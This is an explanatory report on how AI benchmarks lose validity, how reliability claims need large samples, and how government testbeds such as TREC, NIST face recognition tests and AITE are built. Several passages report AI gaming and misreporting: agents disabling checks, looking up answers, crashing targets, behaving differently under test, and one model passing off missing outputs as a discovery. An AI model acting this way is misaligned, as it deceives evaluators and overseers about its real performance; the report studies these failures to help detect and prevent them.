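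Small samples can also mislead people who study benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

### From a high index score to real work

None of these studies compared test scores with what happened when people used a model for real work. Epoch AI, a research group, has come closer to this comparison, but for usefulness rather than safety. It combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has tried models on its own staff's work.

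*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gives AI models tasks including planning research and designing graphics. The models must gather the context and use the tools that an employee would, and the researchers mark the results against the criteria they apply to staff. The first round had 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

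The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, which Hong and colleagues regard as a failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. It might have received full marks on a benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report was complete.

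In November, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six newer models, including those two, on Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees.

The tasks all came from one employer, so the models might do better elsewhere. But the result is good evidence that a model can top a broad index and still not do a particular job well enough. An index also averages over different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

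If the top models on a capability index can still fall short at ordinary work, a benefits office should treat the index as a very weak guide to whether an agent will stay within its authority, which the index isn't designed to measure. Epoch's own tasks would not settle that either.

### How a score loses its meaning

A valid test can become invalid. One cause is contamination, which happens when test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers that it was supposed to work out. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them.

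Developers can also make a test less informative without training on its questions. If a company tries 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, it will gradually favour whatever helps on that test. A supplier that knows the benefits office uses 30 types of case could train its agent on thousands of invented claims of those types. The agent would probably improve on them, but its score would become a poor guide to how it handles other types. This is milder than what eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its 16 drug codes, but it would mislead the office in the same way.

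An agent with access to tools can also exploit the test itself. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of past tests at the American testing centre, then called CAISI. They distinguish "solution contamination", where an agent finds the answer during the test, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. On one cybersecurity benchmark, agents looked up walkthroughs online. On a programming benchmark, some switched off the checks that their code was supposed to pass.

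Cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of attempts on the first benchmark. On the second, agents cheated by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of attempts and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. On the third, at least 4.8% of attempts succeeded because the agent crashed the target computer instead of exploiting the weakness it was meant to find. The true rates could be higher, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. If two models differ by three points on the third benchmark, cheating could explain the whole difference.

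In the benefits test, an agent might learn that the scoring program checks only whether a claim has the label "referred". The agent could then make the payment, add the label and get full marks.

CAISI's *Background* explains that the validity of a measurement depends only on what the evaluator intended, so an evaluator does not need to decide whether the model meant to deceive anyone. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that cheats scores higher than one that respects the spirit of the instructions. The same page describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of well-known benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Evaluators should therefore expect cheating to become more common as models improve, unless they close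 the loopholes.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. If test cases differ noticeably from real ones, a model can learn to treat the two differently, and a good result then shows only how it behaves in tests. Unlike contamination, this problem remains when the questions are new. More realistic test cases help, but evaluators also need evidence from ordinary use.

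### Is an imperfect benchmark better than none?

Stanford University (2025) reports that Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who has spent years finding faults in benchmarks, still thinks they "serve a real public good". Without them, a buyer would have to rely mostly on advertising and a few trials. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark and dispute the result, which is how researchers found most of the faults described above. Some benchmarks also measure a narrow quality well. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics and object only when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

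This defence is sound as long as people draw only modest conclusions from the scores. If a chatbot complies with many of the harmful requests in a benchmark, that is a good reason to keep it away from the public, but a high score does not show that it is safe in general. Officials therefore have better grounds for rejecting a system that fails an imperfect test than for approving one that passes, provided that the test isn't so badly built that it fails good systems.

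Buyers need to know which benchmarks are badly built. In October 2026 Epoch AI began to publish reviews of other people's benchmarks. Stewart (2026) introduced the reviews in *The Epoch Brief*, in the same issue as the news that GPT-6 Astra had found a way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had approved one more benchmark and found three flawed. It could not judge four others because their makers had published too little information.

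Finding flawed questions in a test is easier than finding out that the test measures the wrong thing. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that flags questions with odd patterns of answers, such as one that strong models get wrong and weak models get right. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions that the method ranked as most suspicious turned out to be flawed. A benefits office could use the method to find claims in its test that staff had marked wrongly, but the method would not show that the whole test measured knowledge of the rules when the office wanted to measure restraint.

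### Keeping a test honest

The most direct protection against contamination is to keep the questions secret, which is the principle behind NIST's sequestered testbed. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they have never seen. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators compromise by publishing records for a representative part of the test and holding back the rest.

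Secret questions do not stop an agent from exploiting the scoring, so CAISI recommends stating the rules clearly in the instructions, preventing agents from editing the scoring files, and adding checks that agents do not know about. The benefits office could compare every "referred" label with the payments made. CAISI also uses several AI models to read the records of each test and flag suspicious behaviour for people to examine. It now runs its programming tests without internet access, but it lets agents download software and visit approved sites in cybersecurity tests. Cutting the connection entirely would make those tests less realistic, which would also make them less valid.

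Expert grading can catch failures that automatic scoring misses, such as Astra's imaginary discovery. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, people compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's version. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark first appeared. Such grading is slow and expensive, and experts disagree, as Bean's reviewers did. The office could use software to detect unauthorised payments and save its experienced caseworkers for harder judgements, such as whether a letter amounts to a refusal.

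None of these measures shows that a good score predicts safe behaviour. That requires comparing scores with incidents in use, and there is little research on this. Wang and colleagues compared agent benchmarks with several outside measures, but they describe those measures as stand-ins for real-world harm. The benefits office is better placed than most researchers to make the comparison because it holds the records. Each month, caseworkers could re-examine a random sample of the claims the agent handled and count how often it overstepped. The office shouldn't rely on complaints, since people who receive too much money rarely report it. If agents that score higher on the test overstep at least as often in practice as the others, the office should replace the test.

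The benefits office should retire test cases when they leak, when the benefit rules change or when scores stop predicting what the monthly checks find. It shouldn't retire them just because every agent passes. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-drawing task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. That makes sense for a benchmark that tracks progress, because a task that every model passes no longer separates them. But the office wants every agent to pass its safety test, and the test is still useful when they do, just as crash tests are still useful when cars pass them. The office could replace a third of the cases each year and publish the old ones, so that outsiders can look for mistakes without learning what is in the current test.

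## How much testing does a claim of reliability need?

A test can measure the right thing but still be too small to show that a system is reliable. Suppose a hospital wants AI software to copy medicine doses from doctors' notes into discharge letters, which tell family doctors what to prescribe. The supplier reports that the software copies 97% of doses correctly. The hospital can use this average to estimate how many mistakes to expect, but not where they will occur or how much harm they will do.

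If the software always misreads one unusual abbreviation but gets every other dose right, a pharmacist only needs to check letters with that abbreviation. If instead every dose has a 3% chance of being wrong, the pharmacist has to check them all. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy hides this difference. Average accuracy also counts a formatting slip and a deleted database as one failure each.

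Rabanser and colleagues instead measure an agent's consistency, its robustness to rewording and faulty tools, how well its stated confidence predicts success, and the severity of its failures. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than a combined score for the first three qualities. They left severity out of that score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a good average.

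### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose the supplier improves the software and now claims fewer than one wrong dose in 10,000. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of copying one dose correctly is 1 − *p*, and the chance of copying *n* doses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. The hospital wants to rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean run very unlikely. It therefore looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

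(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. After 300 doses without a mistake, a hospital can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To support a claim of fewer than one mistake in 10,000 doses, it needs about 30,000 without any.

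One failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need about 47,000 trials. The hospital should fix the number of trials and the number of failures it will allow before testing starts. Otherwise the supplier could keep testing until it happened to get 30,000 correct doses in a row.

The product also needs to be much more reliable than the supplier claims. Software that fails once in 10,000 doses has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Even software that fails once in 100,000 doses has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in those trials.

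Running 30,000 trials is cheap, but marking them may be expensive. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each dose would need 1,000 hours. An automatic marker would be faster, but if it wrongly rejected one correct dose in 1,000, it would record about 30 false failures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* (2026) to compare automatic marking with human judgements on a representative sample. To measure rare failures, the hospital would also need a pharmacist to check every reported mistake and many of the answers marked correct.

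### Getting it right every time

Many patients take several medicines. If the software copies each dose correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it copies all five doses correctly for a patient on five medicines is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. About one in seven letters for these patients would contain at least one wrong dose.

The assumption that failures are independent matters a great deal. If the software always fails on 3% of notes and always succeeds on the rest, it will answer correctly all five times when given the same note five times, for 97% of notes. Only repeated testing on the same notes can show whether the software's failures are closer to this pattern or to independence.

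Researchers at Google did such testing for a benchmark of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four runs each, or 16 correct answers in total.

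The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. This measured 86% matches the calculated figure for five doses only by coincidence. The table compares some of the measured results with those expected if each answer had the same independent chance of being correct.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct, measured | All 16 correct, if independent |
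|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than they would have if their failures had been independent, because the failures were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same few questions every time, which is easier to guard against. Across all the models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Small differences on a single try also became large on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 went from less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29 points behind.

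These percentages do not apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had failed. The percentages also do not show that people are more consistent. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but they had only one attempt at each. Still, the results are strong evidence that a score from one try can hide a lot of inconsistency. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern for hospitals where doctors write by hand.

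Inconsistency matters less when the aim is to rank models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces an agent benchmark in which only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict on all three runs. Yet the models' overall scores barely changed between runs, because the inconsistencies mostly averaged out. A buyer could trust that ranking and still not know whether the top model would complete a given task each time.

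### A thousand answers to a hundred questions

Repeating questions shows whether the software answers consistently, but it adds less evidence about overall accuracy than asking new ones. Suppose the hospital gives the software 100 notes ten times each. If the software misreads a note once, it is more likely to misread that note again, so the 1,000 answers are not independent and provide less evidence than answers about 1,000 different notes would.

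Let *m* be the number of answers per note and σ² the variance of a single answer. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers to the same note, which is also the share of the variance that comes from differences between notes. The variance of the sum of one note's answers is:

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With independent answers, the sum would have a variance of just *m*σ². The correlation therefore multiplies the variance by the factor in square brackets, and dividing the total number of answers, *N*, by this factor gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information:

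*N*(effective) = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 182 independent ones. The margin of error grows by the square root of 5.5, or about 2.3 times. If the software copied 90% of the doses correctly, the hospital might report a margin of ±1.9 percentage points when the right figure was ±4.4. The hospital would do better to collect more notes than to test each one a thousand times, because with ρ at 0.5, 100 notes can never be worth more than 200 independent answers, however many times each is tested.

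The same problem weakens claims about rare failures. If the 30,000 clean trials came from 3,000 notes, each tested ten times, the upper bound would be very roughly one failure in 1,800 doses instead of one in 10,000.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the effect can be just as large on real benchmarks. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one from the usual formula. Companies that report such tests without the correction make their results look much more precise than they are.

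### What NIST's guidance would change in a published score

NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 report on the statistics of AI benchmarks, separates two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger class of similar questions. The hospital cares about generalized accuracy because it will use the software on new notes, not on the 100 in the test.

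In the hospital's test, the margin of error is about ±1.3 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.4 points for generalized accuracy. The first margin reflects only uncertainty about how the software would do if it read the same notes again. The second is larger because a different set of notes might have been easier or harder. The carelessly calculated figure of ±1.9 is wrong for both. According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, a company could honestly say that its model beat a rival's on the test, but it would have no good evidence that the model was better at that kind of work.

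NIST suggests that evaluators consider a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, the method treats the chance *p* that a given AI model answers a given question correctly as the result of two things, the model's ability *a* and the question's easiness *b*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*

The evaluator estimates the models' abilities and the questions' easiness together, typically assuming that easiness follows a bell curve. NIST tried this method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and it often gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simpler methods. The added precision depends on extra assumptions, which may be wrong, although evaluators can partly check them against the data.

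The method can also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and exercises in formal logic. The average alone would not show that their answers to any one table problem were more consistent than their answers to any one logic exercise.

AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft in January 2026, covers how to choose an automated benchmark (a test that software can mark) that suits the purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes these practices as voluntary and preliminary. According to Kristen Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise beyond what they tested. Following this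 advice would be a real improvement, because one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, points out.

If the supplier followed both documents, it would have to change its advertised claim from "90% accurate" to something like "90%, plus or minus 4.4 points, for typed notes from adult wards, based on 100 notes tested ten times each with the following settings". AI 800-2 would supply the details of the test and the limits on the claim, and AI 800-3 the reason for using 4.4 instead of 1.3.

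*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that the draft should require several runs of every task, because consistency is worth measuring for its own sake. The draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also wanted tests with reworded instructions, and reports of the worst outcomes as well as the average. They are right about software that acts without supervision, but for a quick comparison of chatbots, one run of many different questions may be a better use of the same money.

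### Who decides how many failures are acceptable?

Statistics can show whether software meets a limit, such as one wrong dose in 10,000, but somebody still has to decide whether that limit is good enough. The International Network's guide, which is based partly on the AI 800-2 draft, leaves out how to interpret results.

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. By the rule of three, showing through testing that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying non-stop. Manufacturers therefore calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and from the backups that take over when a part fails. Software does not wear out as parts do, so they follow strict rules for developing and checking it.

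Under ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Regulators then consider whether the benefits to patients outweigh the remaining risks, and generally do not set one limit for all devices. This approach is more flexible than the aviation target and suits products as different as bandages and pacemakers. But it gives manufacturers considerable influence over the standard their products must meet.

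A regulator could reasonably set limits for mistakes that can kill, such as a tenfold error in a dose of insulin, and let hospitals choose their own limits for minor ones, such as a wrong dose of vitamin D. The supplier should not set either limit alone, because it profits from the sale while patients bear the harm from mistakes.

A sensible starting point is the error rate of the staff who do the work now, since people also copy doses wrongly. But there is good reason to hold the software to a higher standard. Even with the same average error rate, its risk can differ because software used in 200 hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them before anyone notices, while junior doctors' mistakes vary.

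How reliable an agent must be also depends on how much its work is checked. The Princeton researchers suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Backups can also reduce the testing needed. If the software gets one dose in 100 wrong and a separate check catches 99 of every 100 errors, only one wrong dose in 10,000 gets through. The hospital could test the software with a few hundred trials and the check with several hundred deliberate errors.

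This calculation works only if the check doesn't tend to miss the kinds of errors the software makes. A second AI model may therefore be a poor check. In *Humanity's First Exam*, different models often failed the same version of a question, and 15 of the 18 failed one spatial puzzle. A simple program that compares each dose with the normal range for the medicine would probably fail in different ways, although it would miss a wrong dose within that range.

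### A new model or a new ward

A failure rate applies only to the software version, settings and kind of work that were tested. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the 30,000 clean trials are evidence about a product the hospital no longer uses. The new version may well be better on average but may also fail on notes the old one read correctly.

Customers cannot always prevent such changes. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to its successor, so they had to leave it out of the results. Changes to settings can matter as much as changes of version. When the researchers made GPT-6.2 Astra reason less before answering, its score for 16 correct answers fell from 92% to 74%. A supplier that made the same change to save money could invalidate the hospital's test result without replacing the model.

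Repeating the full test after each monthly update would take 360,000 trials a year. A smaller test would give the old and new versions the same few thousand notes and compare their answers one by one. Miller recommends paired comparison because it removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The smaller test would reveal a large decline in performance but could easily miss a new error that occurs once in 10,000 doses. As another partial solution, American medical regulators let manufacturers of AI devices get specified changes approved in advance, along with a plan for testing them.

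A change of use can be just as serious, even if the software stays the same. If the hospital extends the software from adult wards to the children's ward, where doses often depend on a child's weight, the old notes no longer represent the work, and more trials on adults' notes cannot correct for that.

### Checking after release

The hospital also needs to measure failures while the software is in use, because models and uses change. NIST's AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), adds that most tests before release take place in controlled conditions and that the same request can produce different answers. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers and groups monitoring into six kinds: whether a system still works as intended, the health of its computers and networks, how people interact with it, security, compliance with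 rules, and large-scale effects on people.

AI 800-4 lists problems but contains no monitoring method for a hospital to adopt. Workshop participants said there were no standards to monitor against, it was often unclear what to measure, and nobody knew what should happen after an alarm. Close monitoring can also expose private information.

Suppose pharmacists check 300 randomly chosen doses every month. If the failure rate rose to 2%, they would expect to find six mistakes and would almost certainly find at least one, so the hospital would notice a serious decline within a month. But even if they found no mistakes, by the rule of three they would need 100 months of checks to support a claim of fewer than one wrong dose in 10,000, and the supplier would have changed the model many times by then.

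A hundred hospitals that each checked 300 doses could collect the same 30,000 trials in a month. They would have to use the same version of the software, agree on what counts as a mistake and share their results. Rao and colleagues found that such sharing is still immature. Developers often don't know how customers use their models, activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and promises of confidentiality to business customers can prevent developers from sharing other data. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by requiring hospitals to report only the software version, the number of doses checked and the number and severity of the mistakes, which would reveal nothing about individual patients.

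## How is a government testbed for AI built, and what do present ones cover?

A hospital buying a new AI product needs evidence from a testbed, because there are no failure reports from other hospitals to learn from yet. In a testbed, a neutral organisation runs every supplier's product on the same data and repeats the tests as the products change. NIST has run such tests for decades in text search and face recognition. Its testbed for today's general AI models opened in July 2026 and had published results for one model by mid-August.

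### The parts of a testbed

Suppose the health ministry wants a testbed for software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays. It must first decide who may see the images. Publishing them would let outsiders correct errors in the diagnoses that come with them, but would also let developers train their software on them. The ministry may have to keep most of the images secret, since few hospitals would hand over patients' X-rays for publication. It could still publish a few examples so that developers know what to expect.

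This choice affects how the ministry gets access to the software. The images are safest if developers send a copy of their software to run on the ministry's computers. If the ministry sends the images to a developer's servers, the developer could keep them. X-ray software is small enough to hand over, but a leading language model needs many expensive chips, and its owner guards the files that define it. Evaluators therefore often use such models over the internet and rely on a contract that forbids the company from keeping the test questions. Contracts can also give evaluators more access. In a presentation last March, NIST (2026) described agreements that let the American testing centre examine some models before release and attack them, which the companies usually forbid.

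The computing power a testbed needs depends on the task. One server might label 10,000 X-rays in a day, but an agent that takes two hours per case and runs each of 500 cases ten times needs 10,000 hours of running time.

The ministry should score every product with the same published program and report missed cases and false alarms separately for each hospital, make of scanner and type of patient.

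The government must also decide whether to name the developers in the results. Buyers need the names, but if the test is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result will not take part. Anonymous results would attract more companies but help buyers much less.

Containment means keeping the system under test from affecting anything outside the test. X-ray software that only returns a label needs little beyond ordinary computer security, while an agent that can write programs and use a network needs much more. Finally, somebody has to maintain the testbed by adding images from new scanners, correcting diagnoses and replacing test cases that leak.

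### How TREC made text search comparable

In 1990 researchers had no good way to compare programs that search text. The largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, built a much bigger one for the Defense Department's research agency and persuaded the agency to share the data. The first TREC, in 1992, used about 750,000 documents.

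Each TREC collection contains documents, a set of queries, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Research groups run the same queries on their own computers and send NIST their ranked results. They then meet at a workshop to compare methods and discuss what failed.

Relevance judgements were the hard part, because checking 750,000 documents against each of 50 queries would have required 37.5 million of them, or about 312,000 hours of work at 30 seconds each. NIST instead used pooling, in which assessors read only the documents that at least one system ranked near the top, typically in its first 100. With 30 systems, the pool can hold at most 3,000 documents per query, so 50 queries need no more than 150,000 judgements, or 1,250 hours. NIST treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

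Some of those documents are in fact relevant. In 1998 the computer scientist Justin Zobel estimated that TREC's pools had missed many relevant documents, but found that comparisons between systems were still reliable. A safety test also needs accurate miss rates. If doctors checked only the X-rays that at least one program had flagged, a collapsed lung that every program missed would count as healthy. The programs might be ranked correctly even though all their measured miss rates were too low. The ministry would therefore also need doctors to check a random sample of the unflagged images.

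TREC cost about $29 million between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars. Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar returned $3.35 to $5.07 to researchers. The higher figure includes organisations that did not answer their survey. On average, the people they asked said TREC had made possible 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009.

These estimates are weaker than they look because NIST commissioned the study, and the survey asked researchers, most of whom had used TREC, to put a value on it. Few people can say with confidence how web search would have developed without TREC. There is better evidence that text search improved between 1992 and 1997. One team reran successive versions of its search system on the original 1992 collection and found average gains of 20% to 25% a year, though some of this may have come from growing familiarity with the collection.

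Much of TREC's value came from its openness. Of the 93 American respondents, 47% had used the collections for tasks that TREC never studied, and 71% had applied its methods to other data. Outsiders cannot reuse a secret collection in this way, so an agency that withholds its data should publish its scoring programs and methods, which others can reuse without seeing the questions.

TREC also shows that a testbed can lose influence when its upkeep falls behind. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on text search, but told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s because its collections had not grown to match the size of those that search companies used.

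### Face recognition: the developer sends the software

NIST keeps the data for its face recognition evaluations secret. Developers wrap their software in a standard interface, run it through a checking program, encrypt it and send it to NIST, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains for one of the tests. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide, but NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) requires them to accept publication under their own names.

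NIST used to evaluate facial recognition software every two to four years. The technology was changing faster than that, and in 2017 NIST began to accept software at any time for tests that compare one face with another, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). In its main tests, NIST now accepts one submission from each developer every four months.

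Such a limit reduces how much a company can raise its best score by luck. Suppose a company enters several versions of its X-ray software, all with a true accuracy of 90%, in a test with 1,000 images. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of three, the number allowed each year, will score about 0.8 points above the true figure on average, and the best of 50 about 2.1 points above it. The effect is tiny in a test with millions of photographs, but a ministry with 1,000 X-rays should copy the rule.

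In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* shows that new companies were still joining in March 2026. Companies take part partly because buyers use the results. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, relies on NIST's tests for the software it uses, FedScoop reported. The same report noted that error rates in the tests fell by a factor of 20 between 2013 and 2018. Most of that fall came from developers switching to neural networks, rather than from the tests themselves.

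*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) is a good example of what a government testbed can find that a company might not. NIST had 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, with records of age, sex, and race or country of birth, so NIST could calculate separate error rates for each group.

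According to NIST, when the software compared two photographs, false positives (where it took two people for one) were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. An average can hide this difference. If software wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of photographs in one group and 300 in 100,000 in another, and the second group makes up 1% of the pairs tested, the overall rate is about 6 in 100,000.

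Some algorithms from Asian countries showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. In searches of a large database, the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. NIST did not study the causes of the differences, though it suggested that more varied training data might help.

NIST now regularly reports these differences. In 2022 it published a report on how to summarise them, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives error rates for each algorithm's best and worst groups and the ratio between them. In October 2024 ISO published ISO/IEC 19795-10, a standard on estimating and reporting such differences in biometric systems (ISO, 2024). Biometric Update reported that Patrick Grother, who led the 2019 study, contributed to it. The standard came almost five years after the finding, but the committee had working measurements to base it on, which Europe's AI committee mostly lacks.

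The standard covers measuring and reporting, so a regulator would still have to decide how large a difference to accept. NIST tests algorithms, not the finished products that contain them. If an airport's camera underexposes dark skin, the system will fail to recognise some travellers even if the algorithm did well in the laboratory.

### What NIST's newest testbed measures

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) applies the same approach to general AI models. In its road map of 24 July 2026, NIST (2026) lists three purposes for AITE: to host tests as a neutral party, use unreleased data, and measure the state of the art.

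Participants can join as data providers or model providers. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. This could help a hospital group that has good X-rays but no staff to run evaluations, because NIST would run them. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. Participation is voluntary, and NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category of government information that is sensitive but not secret.

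At launch, AITE had three tests, all using images. The table gives the results for the only model listed in NIST's *AITE Test Results* in mid-August. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Task | Trials | Score, with 95% interval | Score without looking at the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Give the probabilities that an image shows one dot, two dots or none | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | At most 0.22 |
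| Human genome | Decide whether all the genetic variants marked in a region are correct | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | Depends on the weights |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and researchers want software to tune them automatically. NIST scores this test by mean squared error. A program that always gave each of the three possible answers a probability of one-third would be off by 2/3 on the right answer and 1/3 on each of the others. If NIST averages over the three numbers, the program's error would be (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) / 3, or 0.22, which is lower than the model's. The genome score averages the rates of two kinds of error, so a coin toss would get 0.50, and the model did worse than that too.

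The public safety score is a weighted sum of missed events and false alarms. The score looks good, but a fire chief would need the two error rates separately to know how many fires the model missed.

NIST calls the model only "Example Model 1". It is an open-source model from autumn 2025, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*, so its scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. But they show that the scoring works and that two of the tests are hard enough to be useful. The evaluation period began in August, but NIST does not appear to have published results for any other model since.

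The road map has four phases, none of them dated. In the current phase, NIST will accept a "very limited number" of further tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. It then plans to widen the variety of tasks, later accept large numbers of them, and finally keep expanding as new needs arise. It eventually hopes to have hundreds of tests. The first three tests have 13,641 trials in total, and at that rate 200 tests would need about 900,000 answers from each model.

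None of AITE's three tasks tests model safety, although Defense One (2026) described AITE as "focused on AI model safety analysis". The tasks do not measure whether a model refuses to help an attacker, stays within its authority or fails dangerously. The "public safety" task, which concerns emergencies on camera, comes closest because a missed fire could kill people. But it measures how well a model recognises events, and a model that did so perfectly could still be unsafe in other work. NIST warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

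AITE's design could still be used for a safety test. The X-ray test would fit almost without change, because AITE already takes images and text and publishes scores with margins of error. A hospital group could supply the images. NIST would need to add error rates for each type of patient, as it did for face recognition, and repeated runs to measure consistency. A health regulator could then set a limit on missed cases and require a result from AITE before sale. Without that requirement, a company whose software did badly in private trials could choose not to enter.

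Testing an agent such as the one that handles rent claims would require far more. NIST would have to give it a simulated payment system, record its actions and contain it. According to NIST, the testing centre, another part of the agency, has already built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to test whether hidden instructions could hijack agents. Connecting such an environment to AITE would combine secret test cases with simulated work.

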